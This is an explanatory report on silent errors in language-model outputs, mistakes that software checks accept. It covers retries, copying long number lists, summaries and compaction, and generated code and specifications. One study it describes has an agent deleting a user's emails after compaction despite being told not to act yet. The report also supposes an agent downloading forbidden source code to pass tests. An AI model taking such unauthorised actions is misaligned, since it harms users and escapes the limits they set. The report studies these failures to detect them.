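# Detecting silent corruption in model-generated outputs

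## Errors that are rejected and errors that pass

Silent corruption is damage to information that no part of a computer system reports. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, cause it when they write something wrong and the software that receives it processes it as if it were right. When a person asks a model to copy a table, edit a contract or fill in a payment form, the output is usually well formed even if a row is missing or a digit has changed. The mistake can then remain in a ledger or a configuration file until somebody compares it with the original. The errors discussed here are accidental.

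The term "silent corruption" comes from computer hardware. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee et al., 2025) uses it for cases where a program finishes normally, with no sign of trouble, but gives different outputs from an error-free run. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) gives the example of a processor that returns 5 for 2 × 3 and logs nothing. In this report, the hardware works and the fault is in what the model wrote. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta et al., 2026) applies the term this way to generated code, and *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) applies it to edited documents.

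### One payment, four mistakes

Suppose a company owes a supplier €1,480.00 and asks a model to turn the invoice into a payment instruction in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
{"to_account": "40718826", "amount": 1480.00, "currency": "EUR"}
```

If the model leaves off the closing bracket, the bank's software cannot read the instruction. The parser, which turns text into fields, stops and returns an error before any other component processes the amount.

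If the model writes the amount as -1480.00, the parser succeeds. The next stage checks each field against a schema, which lists the fields an instruction must have and the values each may take. If the schema requires an amount above zero, this stage sends the instruction back with an error message.

If the model instead swaps two digits and writes the amount as 1840.00, the text still parses, the amount is positive, and the company has enough money to cover it. The bank pays €360 too much and returns a success code. The model could also write another customer's account number. That account exists and is open, and its check digits (extra digits that catch many typing slips) match the rest of the number, so the bank sends the money to a stranger and returns the same success code.

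Whatever the surrounding system returns after an output, be it an error message, a test result, a status code or a new state, is *environment feedback*. The missing bracket and the negative amount are *loud errors*, because the environment rejects or reports them. The exchanged digits and the stranger's account are *silent errors*, because the environment accepts them. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, noticed the same split in what models send to software tools: malformed input typically triggers an error message, while well-formed input with the wrong content passes on to later steps. (They mostly reserve the word "silent" for faults in the tool itself, such as a broken calculator.)

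For a given task, let $A$ be the set of outputs that the environment accepts and $C$ the set of correct outputs. Silent errors are in $A$ but not in $C$, and loud errors are in neither. Some outputs may also be in $C$ but not in $A$, such as the right account number written with spaces that the bank's schema forbids.

The bank's checks determine $A$, but $C$ depends on the invoice, which the bank never sees. An instruction to pay €1,840.00 to account 40718826 is wrong for this invoice but would be correct for some other one. A check that uses only the instruction gives the same result in both cases, so it must either accept the wrong payment or reject the correct one. Better software at the bank can't solve this without more information.

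Still, many errors that pass could have been rejected if someone had written the rule in a form that software can apply. For *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to commercial web services from 27 vendors and scored 219 of those requests. They excluded requests that the services interpreted correctly anyway. When a machine-readable schema contained the constraint, all 111 remaining requests produced an explicit error. When only the written documentation stated it, 44 of 61 failed silently. (Li and colleagues disclose an affiliation with the company whose access layer they used for the tests.) They also examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public interface descriptions and found that only 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint.

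One of their cases shows that a server can accept an invalid value without applying it. In a people-search service, the correct format for a range of company sizes was "51,200", which returned 28,417 matches. Writing the range as "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no range, because the server discarded the filter and still reported success.

No rule about a request's form could catch the error in another case. Users wanted certified pre-owned cars, and the service had a code for them, but the documentation mentioned only "used" and "new" as conditions. In all 23 attempts, the models requested "used" cars and got back plausible listings of the wrong cars. The requests were valid, so detecting the error requires knowing what the user wanted.

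### Omission and alteration

*Silent corruption*, in the strict sense, means silent errors that damage content the output should have preserved. An *omission* leaves out required content, while an *alteration* keeps the content in but changes it. In Laban and colleagues' illustration of an alteration, the butter in a recipe goes from 200 to 800 grams.

An alteration puts a wrong value in the output, where a rule may catch it, as the schema caught the negative amount. An omission is harder to catch because it leaves no value to check. Suppose the company has forty suppliers to pay and the model writes thirty-nine instructions. Each of the thirty-nine has an account, an amount and a currency, so they all pass validation and the missing supplier goes undetected.

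A schema can require a named field, so it would reject an instruction without an amount. But it can detect a missing fortieth entry only if somebody supplies information from outside the output, such as the number forty, the total of the invoices, or the list of suppliers. Haque and colleagues point to allowlists, the lists of users or addresses that a security system lets through. A program with one entry missing from its allowlist still runs but enforces a different policy.

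A hardware fault at Facebook shows how an omission can be detected. Dixit and colleagues traced missing files in a decompression system to a processor that sometimes computed a file's size as zero. The system skipped files of size zero, so it never wrote them to the output database, and later steps had no damaged file to reject. The loss was detected because an application kept its own list of the files that should have been there.

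### Verifiers and rewards

A *verifier* is any procedure, program or model that judges whether an output is correct, such as a software test or a second model that reads the first one's work. The bank's schema becomes a verifier when someone treats its acceptance of an output as evidence that the output is correct. A verifier makes a *false accept* when it passes a wrong output and a *false reject* when it fails a correct one. When the environment serves as the verifier, its false accepts are the silent errors.

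People find false rejects more readily than false accepts, because a correct answer that fails gives somebody a reason to look. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of one test suite that found 28 defects in the verifier, including 24 false rejects and 2 false accepts. In all but one case, the testers had at first blamed the model. One of the false accepts came from a pass mark of 0.9 times the number of cases. With 13 circuit designs, 12 correct ones were enough to pass, so a submission with a provably wrong design got full marks. These counts don't show that false accepts are rare, since nobody complains about an undeserved pass.

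Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to increase a number called the *reward*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies that number. If the check gives one point for anything it accepts, a silent error gets the same reward as a correct answer.

### Retrying until something passes

The usual response to a loud error is to try again, which fixes loud errors. Retrying also affects silent errors, but working out how takes a short calculation.

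Let each attempt be correct with chance $c$, a silent error with chance $s$, and a loud error with chance $l$, where $c + s + l = 1$. Assume that the environment accepts every correct output and that attempts are independent. The system retries after each rejection and delivers the first output that the environment accepts. To deliver a silent error on attempt $k$, it must first draw $k-1$ loud errors and then a silent one, which has probability $l^{k-1}s$. Adding up over all $k$ gives

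$$s + ls + l^2s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-l} = \frac{s}{s+c}.$$

If $c = 0.70$, $s = 0.10$ and $l = 0.20$, a thousand payment instructions without retries yield 700 correct payments, 100 silently wrong ones and 200 error messages. With retries, the error messages disappear, 875 payments are correct and 125 are silently wrong. Retries therefore raise the share of instructions that end in a silent error from 10% to $0.10/0.80 = 12.5\%$. Someone who monitors only the failure count would miss this increase, because that count falls to zero.

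Retrying has not raised the error rate among accepted outputs, which was already 12.5% (100 wrong out of 800). It has replaced visible failures with more accepted outputs, and the same proportion of these contain hidden mistakes.

Limiting the number of attempts changes little. With at most $N$ attempts, the chance of delivering a correct output is $\frac{c}{c+s}(1-l^N)$. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the equivalent formula for a system that draws $N$ attempts at once and picks at random among those the verifier accepts. In the example, three attempts give 86.8% correct, 12.4% silently wrong and 0.8% rejected. More attempts cannot raise the chance of a correct output above $c/(c+s)$, which is 87.5% here.

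Even if every retry succeeded, the result would be only 90% correct, because silent errors in the first attempt never trigger a retry. Agents (models that act through software tools) sometimes retry when a call reports success but the result looks suspicious, though this seems to help little. Li and colleagues recorded 94 runs that ended on an empty result with a success code. In 11 of them, the model retried with a different value before answering, and none of the 11 recovered any data.

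Real counts match the formula in one respect but not in another. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models 72 programming tasks each. An answer was accepted if it passed a set of public checks; otherwise, the model made one fresh attempt. Hidden tests later showed which answers were correct.

| Model | Stage | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
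|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith 1.5 9B | First answer | 37 | 17 | 18 | 31.5% |
| Ornith 1.5 9B | After one retry | 43 | 20 | 9 | 31.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | First answer | 40 | 9 | 23 | 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | After one retry | 45 | 10 | 17 | 18.2% |

The last column, computed from the counts, hardly changes, as the formula predicts. The number of silent errors rises slightly while the number of rejections falls. But the attempts were plainly not independent, because the retried tasks were the hard ones. Ornith failed the public checks on a quarter of its first answers and half of its retries, and Gemma failed on 32% and 74%.

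Rykhtik also tried a second policy, which showed the model its rejected answer and the error message and asked it to repair the answer. For Gemma, this worked about as well as a fresh attempt. For Ornith, 18 repairs produced one correct program and five incorrect ones that passed the checks. The counts are too small to show which policy is better, and no difference was significant after the study's statistical correction. But Ornith's results show that a model can fix the reported fault and still leave the answer wrong.

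Hard tasks can have a lower ratio of $c$ to $s$, in which case applying the formula above to the averages underestimates silent errors. Suppose that three quarters of the payments are easy, with $c = 0.90$, $s = 0.04$ and $l = 0.06$, and a quarter are hard, with $c = 0.10$, $s = 0.28$ and $l = 0.62$. A single attempt still gives 70% correct, 10% silent and 20% loud overall. Retrying until acceptance now leaves silent errors in 4.3% of the easy payments and 73.7% of the hard ones, or 21.6% overall, so more than half of the loud failures have become silent errors.

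Those numbers are invented, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed the pattern in generated programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated 200 attempts per task, accepted any that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and used a much larger test suite to find which accepted programs were wrong. The rate of false accepts rose with the number of attempts allowed, because the easy tasks dropped out early. The rise was steep for some models and gentle for others, and they could not explain the difference. Rykhtik's experiment showed no such rise after one retry, but it had only nine accepted retries for one model and six for the other, too few to rule it out.

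Whether to retry then depends on how much harm a silent error does. Count a correct payment as a gain of 1, a silent error as a loss of $k$, and a rejection as 0. If all tasks are alike, every attempt has an expected value of $c - ks$. With $c = 0.70$ and $s = 0.10$, it is therefore best to keep trying until an output passes if $k$ is below 7, and not to try at all if $k$ is above 7. With the mixture of easy and hard payments, the first attempt is still worth making up to $k = 7$. However, 77.5% of the rejected payments are hard, so a second attempt is worth making only if $k$ is below about 1.2. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar limit in their data. When the loss from a wrong program was four times the gain from a correct one, the best policy for each of the four models they plotted was to stop after five attempts or fewer, even with computing time free.

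## How models drop and alter details when they copy or summarise

Unlike a program that copies a file, a language model copying text from its prompt has no counter to track its position. It writes one *token* (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and before each token it has to work out from the text so far how much of the source it has already copied.

Trained models seem to copy text largely by matching. A mechanism called an *induction head* finds where the last few tokens of the copy occur in the source and writes whatever follows them there. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) points out that this works only if those tokens occur in only one place in the source.

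Long numbers are also hard to copy. A tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, has no single token for a number such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. If it splits digits into groups of three, this number becomes eleven tokens, and an error in any of them makes the number wrong. Random digits also lack the redundancy of ordinary text. In a sentence, spelling, grammar and meaning limit what can come next, so a model that makes a mistake can often recover. After the digits 1264, every digit is equally plausible, and the model can find the right one only in the source. A wrong digit also becomes part of the text the model uses to generate the rest.

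Training does little to prevent rare mistakes because it minimises the average error per token. A model that gets nearly every token right does well on this measure even if most of its long outputs contain a mistake.

### Lists of 100, 300 and 500 numbers

Haque and colleagues measured how often such slips occur. They gave 11 models lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers like the one above, each with 28 digits, and asked for a Python program that contained every number as its own variable. They used two wordings of the request and ran each model 100 times for each combination of wording and list length, which produced 6,600 programs. Their script searched each program for the exact string of each number, so a rounded or reformatted number counted as missing.

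With 100 numbers, 909 of the 2,200 programs were complete. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 were. Results for seven of the models, with the best runs converted from percentages to counts, show how differently they failed:

| Model | Numbers found (list of 100) | Complete lists of 100 | Numbers found (list of 300) | Best run, out of 300 | Best run, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 100% | 100% | 73.9% | 269 | 271 |
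| gpt-oss 20B | 99.85% | 99.0% | 52.9% | 265 | 259 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 66.5% | 23.2% | 144 | 135 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 94.5% | 11.3% | 150 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 94.5% | 3.7% | 121 | 94 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 36.38% | 0% | 13.4% | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B | 44.79% | 0% | 3.7% | 61 | 61 |

If a model copies each item in a list correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it copies all $N$ items correctly with probability $q^N$, so longer lists are more likely to contain errors. Llama 3.3 70B found 99.67% of the numbers in lists of 100. At that rate, it should produce a complete list of 300 with probability $0.9967^{300} \approx 0.37$, or about 74 times in 200 runs, but it never produced one.

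The formula fails here because $q$ did not stay constant. On lists of 300, Llama 3.3 70B found only 23.2% of the numbers, which is too few for rare slips alone to explain.

The independence assumption fails too, even on the short lists. If omissions were independent, $0.9738^{100}$, or 7%, of DeepSeek-R1 70B's lists would be complete, but 94.5% were. Its missing numbers came from a few bad runs, each of which lacked nearly half the list on average. The two Llama models found almost exactly the same share of the numbers, but the smaller one completed 94.5% of its lists and the larger one only 66.5%. The averages imply that when the larger model failed, it usually missed just one number in a hundred, which is harder to notice than a list with half its entries gone. Because omissions can be clustered or scattered, per-item accuracy gives little idea of how many documents contain an error.

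In one of the two kinds of failure that Haque and colleagues describe on the long lists, the program contains part of the list and then stops. A limit on output length could explain some of these cases. In the best runs in the table, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 both stopped at about 61 numbers, and gpt-oss 120B at about 270, whether the list had 300 entries or 500. A model that was losing track of the list would be unlikely to stop at the same count both times. Haque and colleagues suspect such a limit, but they did not examine the raw outputs and so couldn't confirm it. If they are right, the absence of complete lists at 300 entries partly reflects how they ran the models, and with a higher limit complete lists would disappear only at a greater length.

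They call the second kind *derailment*, where the output looks like code but contains none of the expected numbers. This happened in 45.2% of the runs with 300 numbers and 56.5% of those with 500. The median run of gpt-oss 20B on 300 numbers contained 214 of them, but a quarter of its runs contained none. Length alone does not explain derailment, because the same model derailed in only 6.5% of its runs on 500 numbers.

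Exact-string scoring gives zero both to a program that rounded every number and to one that invented them all. It also cannot distinguish omissions from alterations. Haque and colleagues did not report whether the programs ran, so nobody knows how many of these failures would have been silent.

The 11 models are also old by the standards of 2026, as most date from 2024 or earlier. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Newer models do much better on short texts. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by asking them to repeat up to 60 pages of text, one page at a time. All ten reproduced 100.0% of the words correctly. On pages from coding sessions, GPT-5.4 mini fell to 96.8%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 99.9% or above. But repeating a single page is much easier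 than repeating 500 long numbers, so these results don't show that the problem with long lists has gone away.

### Repetition and near-identical strings

Random text is easier than repetitive text for a model that copies by matching, because a few characters are enough to identify a position in it. In a string of 300 identical letters, every position looks the same. Guo and colleagues tested frontier models on both kinds of string, with 50 trials per length. Models that copied random letters almost perfectly sometimes failed badly on long runs of one letter. Given 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one recorded trial, stopped early in another, and returned nothing in a third.

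To copy a run of one repeated letter, a model only has to keep writing that letter, but it needs a count to stop at the right point. Guo and colleagues prove that one class of models eventually loses this count. These models get information about position only from an adjustment to attention (the weighting of earlier tokens) that becomes constant beyond some distance. To compute attention, the model adds up one contribution per earlier token, and the computer rounds the running total at each step. If a total is kept to three significant figures, adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,001, which rounds back to 1,000, so the total stops growing. In the same way, one more repeated letter eventually changes nothing in the model's calculation, so if the model wrote the letter last time, it will write it again and never stop.

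The proof does not cover rotary position encoding, a widely used method that represents position by rotating the vectors used to compute attention. However, small models that Guo and colleagues trained with this encoding also failed. On strings close to 2,000 letters long, the longest in their training data, these models correctly copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of strings that repeated a single letter. Results varied widely between training runs.

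Guo and colleagues then gave a small model something closer to a counter. Its first layer recorded each token's distance from the start of its segment as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13, so a distance of 23 becomes 3, 2, 1 and 10. No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 share all four remainders. The model correctly copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters, however repetitive, and about 98% or more of strings up to length 5,000. At length 5,008, just after the remainders start to repeat, accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. This is strong evidence that the difficulty lies in keeping track of position, since the model copied well until its positions stopped being distinct.

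Business data is often repetitive, with columns of zeros or rows that differ in one field. Near-identical identifiers should cause a similar problem, though this is a prediction from the matching mechanism, not a measured result. Suppose that a company's supplier list contains the accounts 40718826 and 40718862. Once a model has written 407188, those digits match both accounts, so it can only use the surrounding context to choose between them, and the wrong choice would still be a real account. Haque and colleagues propose a suitable test, using numbers that share a long prefix and differ only in their last digits, but they did not run it.

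Models also misread characters in images, which matters for agents that work from screenshots or scanned documents. Zhang and colleagues turned pages of text into images and asked the same ten models to transcribe them. Every model got at least 97.2% of the words right. The researchers also calculated a separate score for tokens containing a digit, an @ sign or the characters "://", which include most amounts, account numbers and addresses. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 99.4% on all words to 92.7% on these tokens, and GPT-5.4 nano's fell from 97.2% to 92.5%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on them.

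Many of the errors were in long runs of digits. One account number on the pages was `US133000000121212121212`, which has six zeros in a row. GPT-5.4 mini dropped one of the zeros and Grok 4.3 added two. The models did better with email addresses, which have a more recognisable structure, and transcribed 906 of 914 correctly. The miscounted zeros resemble the failure Guo and colleagues describe, but the cause may be different, because the models repeated the same pages perfectly when given them as text.

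Whether such an error is detected can depend on whether the system receiving the output has the original to compare it with. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the booking code "WUNA5K" as "WUNASK", which has the right length and uses permitted characters, so a format check would not catch the mistake. In code editing, the model must quote the line it wants to replace. The editing tool compares the quotation with the file and rejects the edit if they differ, even by a single missing underscore. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read code as images instead of text, the share of its edits that failed this way rose from 0.8% to 37.4%.

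### What summaries leave out

A summary is supposed to leave things out, but a model can leave out something that is needed later. Agents face this problem whenever a task outgrows the model's *context window*, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. The software around the model then usually performs *compaction*, which means it has the model summarise the work so far, replaces the history in the context with that summary, and continues from there.

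Most agents store the full history, but rereading it for every question would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that producing a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Deployed agents therefore continue from the existing summary, and the next compaction summarises that summary. A detail left out of one summary will normally be missing from later ones unless it also exists somewhere else, such as in a file.

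The model must also write the summary before anyone knows what the next question will be. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a game with two players. The first sees the whole history and sends a message of limited length, and the second must answer a question using only that message. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so in the game. Computer scientists have studied such messages for decades, and the known lower limits on their length therefore also apply to summaries, however well the model writes.

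Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a real system, Anthropic's compaction service. They put 15,000 items into its context and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses, and a control experiment traced the errors to the compaction. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, did substantially better in the same space. The test is harsh because 15,000 arbitrary items have no gist to summarise. Most working histories do have a gist, and compaction damages the details outside it.

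Instructions about how to do a task are often among the details that models drop when they summarise. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b a mailbox and asked it to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

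The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Wang and colleagues' counts imply that the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction doesn't explain all of the deletions. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue", so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials, but the difference is still large.

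In their main experiment, they wrote 15 instructions of this kind, called *side constraints*, and inserted each into the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings (chat, tool use and research). After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the constraint in any wording. On average, 17% of the constraints survived, though the share kept by GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% in its worst case to 98% in its best.

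The length of the history had a large effect on how many constraints survived. With 10,000 tokens of tool use, about 90% did, and the share fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, so they had to fit ten times as much material into the same space.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether losing a constraint changed what a model did. They gave it a choice between two actions, only one of which obeyed the constraint. A model may pick the right action by luck or habit, so they corrected for that:

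$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{never}}}{c_{\text{fresh}} - c_{\text{never}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{after}}$ is the rate of obedient choices after compaction, $c_{\text{never}}$ the rate when the constraint never appeared, and $c_{\text{fresh}}$ the rate when it appeared just before the question. If these were 59%, 50% and 95%, effective retention would be 9/45, or 20%. All the open-weight models tested as summarisers fell well short of 100%.

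The chat setting was somewhat artificial. Each history joined about 128 unrelated conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as no longer in force. But summarisers also dropped most of the constraints in real material. Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from people's reports of software problems and paired them with the long sessions in which agents had worked on those problems. The best summariser kept 28.6% of the constraints.

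The models could recognise the constraints when that was their only job. Wang and colleagues had a separate step extract them from the history and attach them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% in all three settings. Asking the summariser itself to look after constraints helped less, and in the chat setting it still kept fewer than 40%. (Developers can also train the summariser to keep such content, which is a question of how to design the reward.)

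### Why benchmark scores miss the loss

Frontier models keep more of their instructions, but they lose some too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on tasks that run for hours. In one task, ProgramBench, the agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, and must write source code that behaves the same way. The request forbids copying the original, using the internet, and building the new program around the old one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each compaction summary and reported which of these three rules were missing. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

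The $q^N$ argument is wrong here too, but this time it is too pessimistic. If every compaction kept each rule with probability 2/3, fewer than 2% of the rules would survive ten rounds, but about a third did. A rule that gets into the first summary seems to have a good chance of staying in the later ones, perhaps because it is then part of a short text that the model condenses only slightly.

Salle and colleagues also studied real sessions between programmers and agents. Compaction dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

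These losses hardly affected most scores. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction started from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted their history 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting and at most twice at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The samples were small (three papers, two programs and two runs of each configuration), so the study could have missed a modest effect on the other models.

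The scores hold up because an agent's progress is mostly saved in files. If the summary omits how a function works, the agent can open the file and read it again. Saving the entire history to disk did not improve scores, as one would expect if the agent could already recover what it needed for the tests. But the rules appear only in the first message, so once a summary omits them, the agent has nowhere else to find them.

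The tests check what the finished program does, not how the agent produced it. In the notation used earlier, the rules help to define $C$, the set of correct outputs, but have no effect on $A$, the set that the environment accepts. An agent that loses the ban on internet access and downloads the original source code could even pass more tests than one that obeys, so a stable score is not evidence that the agent still has the rules. Losing a rule doesn't always lead to breaking it, since the agent may have no reason to do what the rule forbids.

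### Wrong words and missing words

When a model has to produce fluent text, a replaced detail can be harder to notice than a missing one, though people tend to worry about gaps. Speech recognition shows the difference well because its standard measure counts replacements and omissions separately.

Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, tested the speech recogniser in a memory aid for people who forget what others have told them. They played it recordings of people reading aloud, first without added noise and then with increasing amounts. The error rate rose from 5.70% of words to 10.58%. Nearly all of the increase came from the recogniser replacing spoken words with wrong ones, which rose from 5.36% to 9.85%, while missing words rose only from 0.15% to 0.27%.

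Suppose a doctor says to take a tablet every six hours. If the transcript reads "take one every hours", a reader can see that a word is missing and ask about it, but "take one every eight hours" looks correct. The memory aid will store the wrong instruction, retrieve it when the patient asks, and cite it as evidence. Jawaid and colleagues argue that this makes substitutions worse than gaps for such a system. They did not test whether people notice gaps more often than substitutions, but the argument is persuasive for ordinary sentences, where the grammar shows that a word is missing.

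A gap is easier to notice than a substitution only if something marks where the content should be. The list of thirty-nine payments in the earlier example had no visible gap, and a summary that omits a rule still reads well.

Checking a summary against its source helps only if the source is accurate. Jawaid and colleagues keep the relevant part of the original transcript beside each stored note, so that a user who doubts an answer can check it. This would expose a bad summary but not a speech recognition error, because a wrongly transcribed "eight" will appear in both the transcript and the note.

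## What running the output does and does not catch

Software that uses a model's output can reject it at several stages, and later stages need more information than earlier ones. Suppose a model writes a program that calculates refunds and enters them in a database.

| Stage | What it compares the output with | What it rejects | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The grammar of the language | A missing bracket | Any well-formed program |
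| Type or schema validation | A list of permitted fields and values | Text where an amount should be | A wrong amount within the permitted range |
| Running without an exception | What the computer can carry out | A reference to a missing column | A calculation on the wrong column |
| Passing tests | Known results for chosen inputs | A wrong refund in a tested case | A wrong refund in an untested case |
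| Reaching the right final state | The records that should exist afterwards | A refund that never reached the database | A correct refund that broke a rule on the way |

The first three stages use no information about the task, so they can't distinguish a correct program from a valid program that does some other job. Tests and final-state comparisons do use information about the task, but only what somebody has put into them.

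### Programs that run and answer the wrong question

A program that answers a question about official statistics can run normally and still be wrong. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. For each question, the model wrote a Python program that fetched figures from Eurostat's public interface and printed an answer. Eurostat's datasets hold many related measures under short codes, so a program that picks nominal instead of real GDP still gets a plausible number.

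Necula counted an answer as exactly correct only if the program ran, used the right dataset and filters, and gave a result with the right shape, values and unit. The reference answers came from saved copies of the data. The model answered every question three times under each of four conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

| Condition | What the model received | Programs that ran | Exactly correct | Silent errors among programs that ran |
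|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question and the output format | 71 | 25 | 46 (64.8%) |
| B | The same, plus a card describing the dataset | 69 | 46 | 23 (33.3%) |
| C | As B, with up to two repairs guided by error messages | 90 | 69 | 21 (23.3%) |
| D | As B, with up to two fresh attempts and no error messages | 87 | 69 | 18 (20.7%) |

The card listed the dataset's codes and explained its units. It nearly doubled the number of correct answers but had almost no effect on how many programs ran, so someone who monitored only crashes would have missed the improvement.

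Most of the improvement came from choosing the right data, as answers with wrong filters fell from 39 to 4. Of the 39 silent errors left in conditions C and D combined, 15 had the wrong shape, 13 had the wrong unit (such as percent instead of percentage points), 6 had wrong values, and only 5 had wrong filters.

In C, a rejected program went back to the model with an error message, while in D the model received only the original question again. Both conditions ended with 69 correct answers. Of the 20 runs sent for repair in C, 14 were exactly correct in the end (70%), compared with 10 of the 15 restarted in D (67%).

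The likely reason is that the rejected programs had mostly trivial faults. Condition B used the same first prompt, and 15 of its 21 failures were programs that imported one forbidden Python module. A fresh program may leave out the import by chance, even if the model isn't told about it. The error messages also contained nothing about statistics, so they could not help the model choose a better measure or unit. Necula warns that the experiment could have missed a small effect, since the 95% interval for the difference between C and D runs from −12.2 to 13.3 percentage points. Richer messages might do better.

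Necula's counts imply that retrying did not reduce the share of silent errors, even though the table shows 33.3% without retrying and just over 20% with it. In C, 15 of the 70 programs that ran at the first attempt were silently wrong (21.4%), and the share after the repairs was 23.3%. In D, the share went from 15 of 74 (20.3%) to 20.7%. Silent errors were already less common in C and D before any retry, probably by chance, since the first prompt was the same as in B. Retrying then added six silent errors in C and three in D, much as the formula for retries predicts.

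An earlier run of the experiment had the opposite problem, a verifier that rejected correct answers. The instructions had not told the model which key to use when it listed countries in a ranking. Programs wrote `"geo": "RO"` for Romania, but the scoring script accepted only `"code"`. Condition C scored 53.3% in that run and 76.7% once the instructions specified the key and the form of the unit. When Necula rescored the original outputs and allowed any key, the score rose to 74.4%, so false rejects accounted for nearly all of the gap.

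### Specifications that encode a different problem

Some systems have a model translate a problem into a formal language, then pass the translation to a *solver*, a program that finds answers by exact methods. The solver's guarantee applies only to the translation, which may not match the problem the person described.

Suppose a text says that each guest ordered either fish or meat, and that Ana ordered fish. A reader concludes that she did not order meat. If the model translates "either … or" as a logical "or" that allows both, the solver cannot determine whether she ordered meat. It gives no error message because it has correctly processed the formula it received.

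In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate logic, scheduling and optimisation, and planning problems into specifications. They then counted how many of the wrong specifications failed to run and how many ran.

| Kind of problem | Wrong specifications | Wrong but ran | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1,088 | 957 | 88.0% |
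| Constraints and optimisation | 220 | 86 | 39.1% |
| Planning | 187 | 187 | 100% |
| All | 1,495 | 1,230 | 82.3% |

When Vaccarino and colleagues repaired only the specifications that had failed to run, accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points on the constraint problems, because most wrong specifications there produced an error. Accuracy stayed level on logic and planning because nearly all the wrong specifications ran and so were not repaired.

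Fresh attempts helped little here, unlike in the Eurostat experiment. On the logic problems, the two Anthropic models were right on 78.6% of single attempts. Someone who already knew the answer and could pick any correct specification out of three attempts would have raised this only to 81.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer all three times on 493 of 500 problems from one logic benchmark. A new attempt may avoid a forbidden import, but a model that misreads a problem usually misreads it again.

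Running additional checks with a solver can reveal more wrong specifications. Vaccarino and colleagues used one to check whether the premises contradicted each other, and whether a conclusion and its opposite were both still possible. For planning problems, they also compared the number of objects mentioned in the text with the number in the specification. On logic problems, their checks flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications, but also 42.6% of the correct ones. Some false alarms are hard to avoid because "undetermined" is the right answer for about a third of the problems.

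Running a generated specification catches mistakes best when they leave some trace in the solver's behaviour. A missing constraint may leave none. For example, if a timetable must keep two exams apart and the model leaves out this rule, the solver has an easier problem and returns a timetable sooner.

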